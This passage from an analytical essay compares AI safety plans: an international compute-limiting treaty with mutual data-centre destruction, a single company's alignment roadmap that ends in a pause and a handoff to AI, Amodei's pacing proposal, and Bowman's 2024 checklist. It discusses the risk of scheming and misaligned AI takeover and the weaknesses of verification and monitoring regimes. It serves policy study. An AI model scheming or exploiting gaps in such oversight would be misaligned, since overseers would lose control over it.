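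A halt might well be more stable, because inspectors would have a simpler rule to check and nobody would be building new data centres. The paper accepts that people who expect the deal to last, and who doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety, should prefer Plan S. It adds that the best versions of Plan S include a plan for resuming development. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes close, since it sets a condition for ending the halt. The two camps then disagree mostly about how soon to restart, which depends on how useful AI is to alignment researchers, a question people can study.

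### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, makes the most serious technical criticism of Plan A. Under the plan, countries hold back improvements in software from about 2030 but keep building data centres, so computing capacity grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapses, developers can use all of that capacity to race. By the project's own rule, AI would improve itself about 25 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040, so a year's progress could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Anyone who broke the deal could also adopt every method that regulators had allowed companies to publish but not to use.

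A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts the transition speeds, because more chips will not shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. This is the problem of serial steps again, and it makes a one-day transition hard to believe. But Davidson's argument needs only a transition too fast for governments to manage, and a two-month transition might be fast enough.

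The plan includes a safeguard against this danger, called *mutually assured compute destruction*. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres.

Davidson doubts that a government would detect cheating and destroy the data centres within days, but he worries more that it would choose not to destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works without anyone firing, but here a government would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would probably lose its chip factories and robots as well, since otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have more than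 half as much computing power as the United States, but after mutual destruction both countries would rely on reserves, and China's would have only a tenth as much computing power as the United States'.

*Five counterintuitive insights* defends the new data centres by arguing that inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. A country that could not defend its data centre beside a rival would destroy the centre before letting the rival take it, so nobody would need to drop bombs. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that the expansion is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable. Davidson's doubts are about the last two conditions.

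The damage to the plan depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose the deal has an even chance of lasting ten years, with a 95 per cent chance of a great future if it does. If a collapse leaves the world with the 20 per cent chance it would have had without a slowdown, the overall chance of a great future is 57.5 per cent. If a collapse makes a great future impossible, it is still 47.5 per cent, more than twice the chance under racing. But someone who thinks the race has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well could reasonably conclude that Plan A makes things worse. Davidson makes the same point about people who see little danger in the default course.

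Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips first and let software improve slowly. Software leaks more easily, and software progress may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but notes that governments can add data centres after a freeze and will find it very hard to demolish those they have already built. This is a good argument for trying the freeze first. The London flood planners reasoned similarly when they put off the expensive choice between barriers. Davidson still supports the basic idea of Plan A.

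### Political assumptions and surveillance

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors gave the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. He objects that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A commenter on the announcement argued more concretely that politicians do not usually connect AI with China, and that a president who feared powerful AI companies might just seize them, a possibility the scenario does not consider.

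Plan A can be worth preparing even though it probably won't happen. On the figures above, raising its chance by one percentage point would raise the chance of a great future by 0.375 percentage points, if the alternative were no slowdown at all. But the scenario includes little about how to make Plan A more likely. A consultant whom the project paid to criticise drafts argued that both governments will worry about AI at home long before superintelligence, and that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic rules. A national audit law would be one such rule.

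The authors expect China to agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. China's leaders may not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. A member of the project replied that whichever country falls behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but the country in the lead has to agree too, and if the two are nearly level, each may expect to win.

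The same critique found that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn continually while in use. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable and American ones think it is dangerous, so the president telephones Xi and they "bargain and threaten" until both ban it. A government about to make much of its economy vulnerable to its greatest rival would want to know beforehand who decides such cases. The project replied that it would welcome any better procedure and that even this unstructured arrangement improves on the present. The second claim is plausible, but without a procedure the governments might not sign at all. The critic later added that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts may disagree about whether AI progress has become dangerous. The critic also said that a government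 might destroy the other's data centres for some unrelated advantage.

The monitoring also creates a danger at home, because inspectors would have physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI at a time when most business and political work would pass through AI. According to the critique, about a millionth of all computing power would be reserved for fully private use. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objected more broadly that the plan would give the state the tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already see into data centres, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see too. Plan A's writers have also said that it would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private.

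These are real concessions, but nothing in the deal forces a government to respect privacy. One commenter thought that whoever carries out such a plan will prefer the version that gives them more power.

Krier also called the plan too rigid. The case for the plan is stronger on this point, because ten extra years would leave far more room for trial and error than a race would. *Additional research for Plan A*, which the same authors published the day after the scenario, sets out open questions about whether the plan is feasible or even desirable.

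Verification gets harder as the plan succeeds, because there are more chips to track. To be sure that no more than 10,000 chips are missing, governments have to account for 99 per cent of a million chips but 99.99 per cent of a hundred million. Inspectors would therefore have to improve at least as fast as the number of data centres grew. The plan depends less on economic growth. The scenario forecasts that AI will multiply output within a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers this too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

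### A roadmap for one responsible company

If governments do not act, companies make the decisions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the project's rough notes for the situation Greenblatt calls Plan C. In this situation, a company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, and its managers will make large sacrifices for safety, including a delay of several months, but would still rather go ahead than lose.

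The roadmap has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labour of AI research about three times as productive. Until then AI is too weak to be a direct threat to humanity or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation** covers the period when AI becomes both a serious danger and a great help. The company tries to reduce the danger and get as much useful safety work out of its systems as it can.
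3. **A pause** begins when AI is capable enough to take over both AI development and continuing safety research. The company spends most of its lead on making sure that this AI is trustworthy.
4. **After the handoff**, AI manages further development and people no longer need an overall strategy.

The company has to keep part of its lead for the fourth phase, because its AI will also need time to work safely. A company with a six-month lead might pause for five months and keep the last month for that phase. But it would have to know how far ahead it was, which is hard because competitors keep their best systems secret. If the real lead were three months, a rival would overtake it during the pause.

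The right moment to pause also depends on circumstances. The company should stop earlier if it has an unusually large lead, and may have to if it can no longer manage the systems it has. If Chinese developers make progress mainly by stealing its work, it can slow down without losing much of its lead, since they will slow down too. It might build more capable systems before handing over if it had strong evidence that they would not scheme.

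Another exit is for the company to let competitors overtake it, devote everything to safety research and give them the results. According to the roadmap, executives would almost never accept this, though it might look like the right choice in hindsight. A further option is to improve human intelligence, perhaps by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with massive help from AI, which is much longer than any lead the plan assumes.

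The roadmap describes itself as a "very rough draft" and says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". It recommends the plan only as the best use of too few resources, and says real companies will probably behave less sensibly. The plan still passes the sufficiency test, which sets a deliberately low standard, because there are plausible futures in which alignment proves manageable and a few months are enough.

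The roadmap's consistency is more doubtful. To buy time, the company's AI would work both on verification technology for an international agreement and on weapons that could extend the leading country's advantage. A Chinese official who learned of the weapons would have less reason to trust the verification. The roadmap includes several ways out, but the same managers control nearly all of them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows how easily this single point of control can fail.

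Even so, the roadmap adds some protection that Plan A lacks alone. A company that carried out the roadmap's first two phases well would have better safety methods and tools to offer if governments later took charge. There may not be much time for the first phase, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that the roadmap's threefold threshold may be near, although the two measure different things.

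### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The order makes sense because evaluators inside each company could tell its rivals whether it was holding back, and a government whose own companies had accepted a limit would have more to offer in negotiations abroad.

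Most of the visible progress has been on the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. The outside auditors due under the White House accord are a weaker version of the same idea. Each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who checks a company's monitoring may see much less than an evaluator who works beside its researchers every day.

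To deal with that last problem, Anthropic had earlier suggested that the law should require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators would receive ratings, and a system for assigning evaluators to developers would keep companies from shopping for the most lenient one. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law goes that far. Adding an assignment system to the accord's minimum standards would be an easy improvement.

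Coordination within the industry has led to conversations about safety, a lawsuit and a request for an exemption from competition law, but companies have not agreed on a common pace. International cooperation has led to the dialogue between Washington and Beijing and the incident channel, but neither limits training.

The three steps would not be enough even if everyone took them, because a slower pace makes AI safer only if researchers use the extra time well. The plan is short, but it would withstand the failure of some steps better than one might expect. Evaluators would still be useful if the companies never agreed on a pace and the talks with China failed, as long as the companies kept giving them access.

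### The plan of 2024

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist of what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to get right. It began with preparation, which included keeping up with the most capable AI, securing it and making early transformative systems safe enough to use. Those systems would then do much of the remaining research on aligning stronger ones. Bowman thought transformative AI, if it was possible, would probably arrive within the decade.

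This last assumption has held up well so far, since many forecasts have moved earlier. The assumption that AI would become useful in research has also held up well, though METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns AI development in general. There is much less evidence for the separate assumption that companies will direct enough of this AI labour to safety.

The assumption that voluntary commitments would hold under competition has failed in at least one important case, Anthropic's promise to pause. Karnofsky thought such commitments would eventually need regulation, but only part of that regulation has come. People in 2024 also counted on tests to give warning before AI became dangerous, but the best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

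The checklist was also not fully consistent. A developer that has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research will find it hard to stop when its safeguards are not ready, because it may fall behind.

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from spring 2026, looks back on the 2024 plan as its author understood it. The author thinks the situation is much worse than it was two years earlier, partly because of what happened to governance and policy plans, but answers the title's question with no.

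One person's retrospective is weak evidence about why a plan failed. The author wrote it very quickly for a writing residency, and people in the field had no single agreed plan in 2024, so the account depends heavily on which ideas the author remembers as "the plan". It is also easy to remember assumptions as more naive than they were. The posts appeared before Illinois passed its audit law and before the attack on Hugging Face, the White House accord and the dialogue with China. Some of the pessimism about policy in them may already be out of date, although none of those later measures limits how fast companies develop AI. Bowman's checklist is the better document to test, since he wrote it before he could know the outcome.

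### Results of the four tests

| Plan | Consistency | Order | Sufficiency | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040: Plan A | Partial: open research also helps secret projects | Partial: governments may have to sign before the verification tools are ready | Passes, if the deal lasts | Weak: a collapse could start a faster race |
| Company roadmap | Partial: weapons work could spoil an international agreement | Passes, if the company knows its lead | Barely passes: the authors think failure more likely than success | Partial: several exits, one management |
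| Amodei's three steps | Partial: competition law obstructs a common pace | Passes | Fails: slowing down does not solve alignment | Partial: evaluators help even without the other steps |
| Bowman's 2024 checklist | Partial: staying at the frontier makes it hard to stop | Passes, if AI can do safety research before it becomes too dangerous | Passes, if alignment is manageable | Weak: most of it depends on one company |
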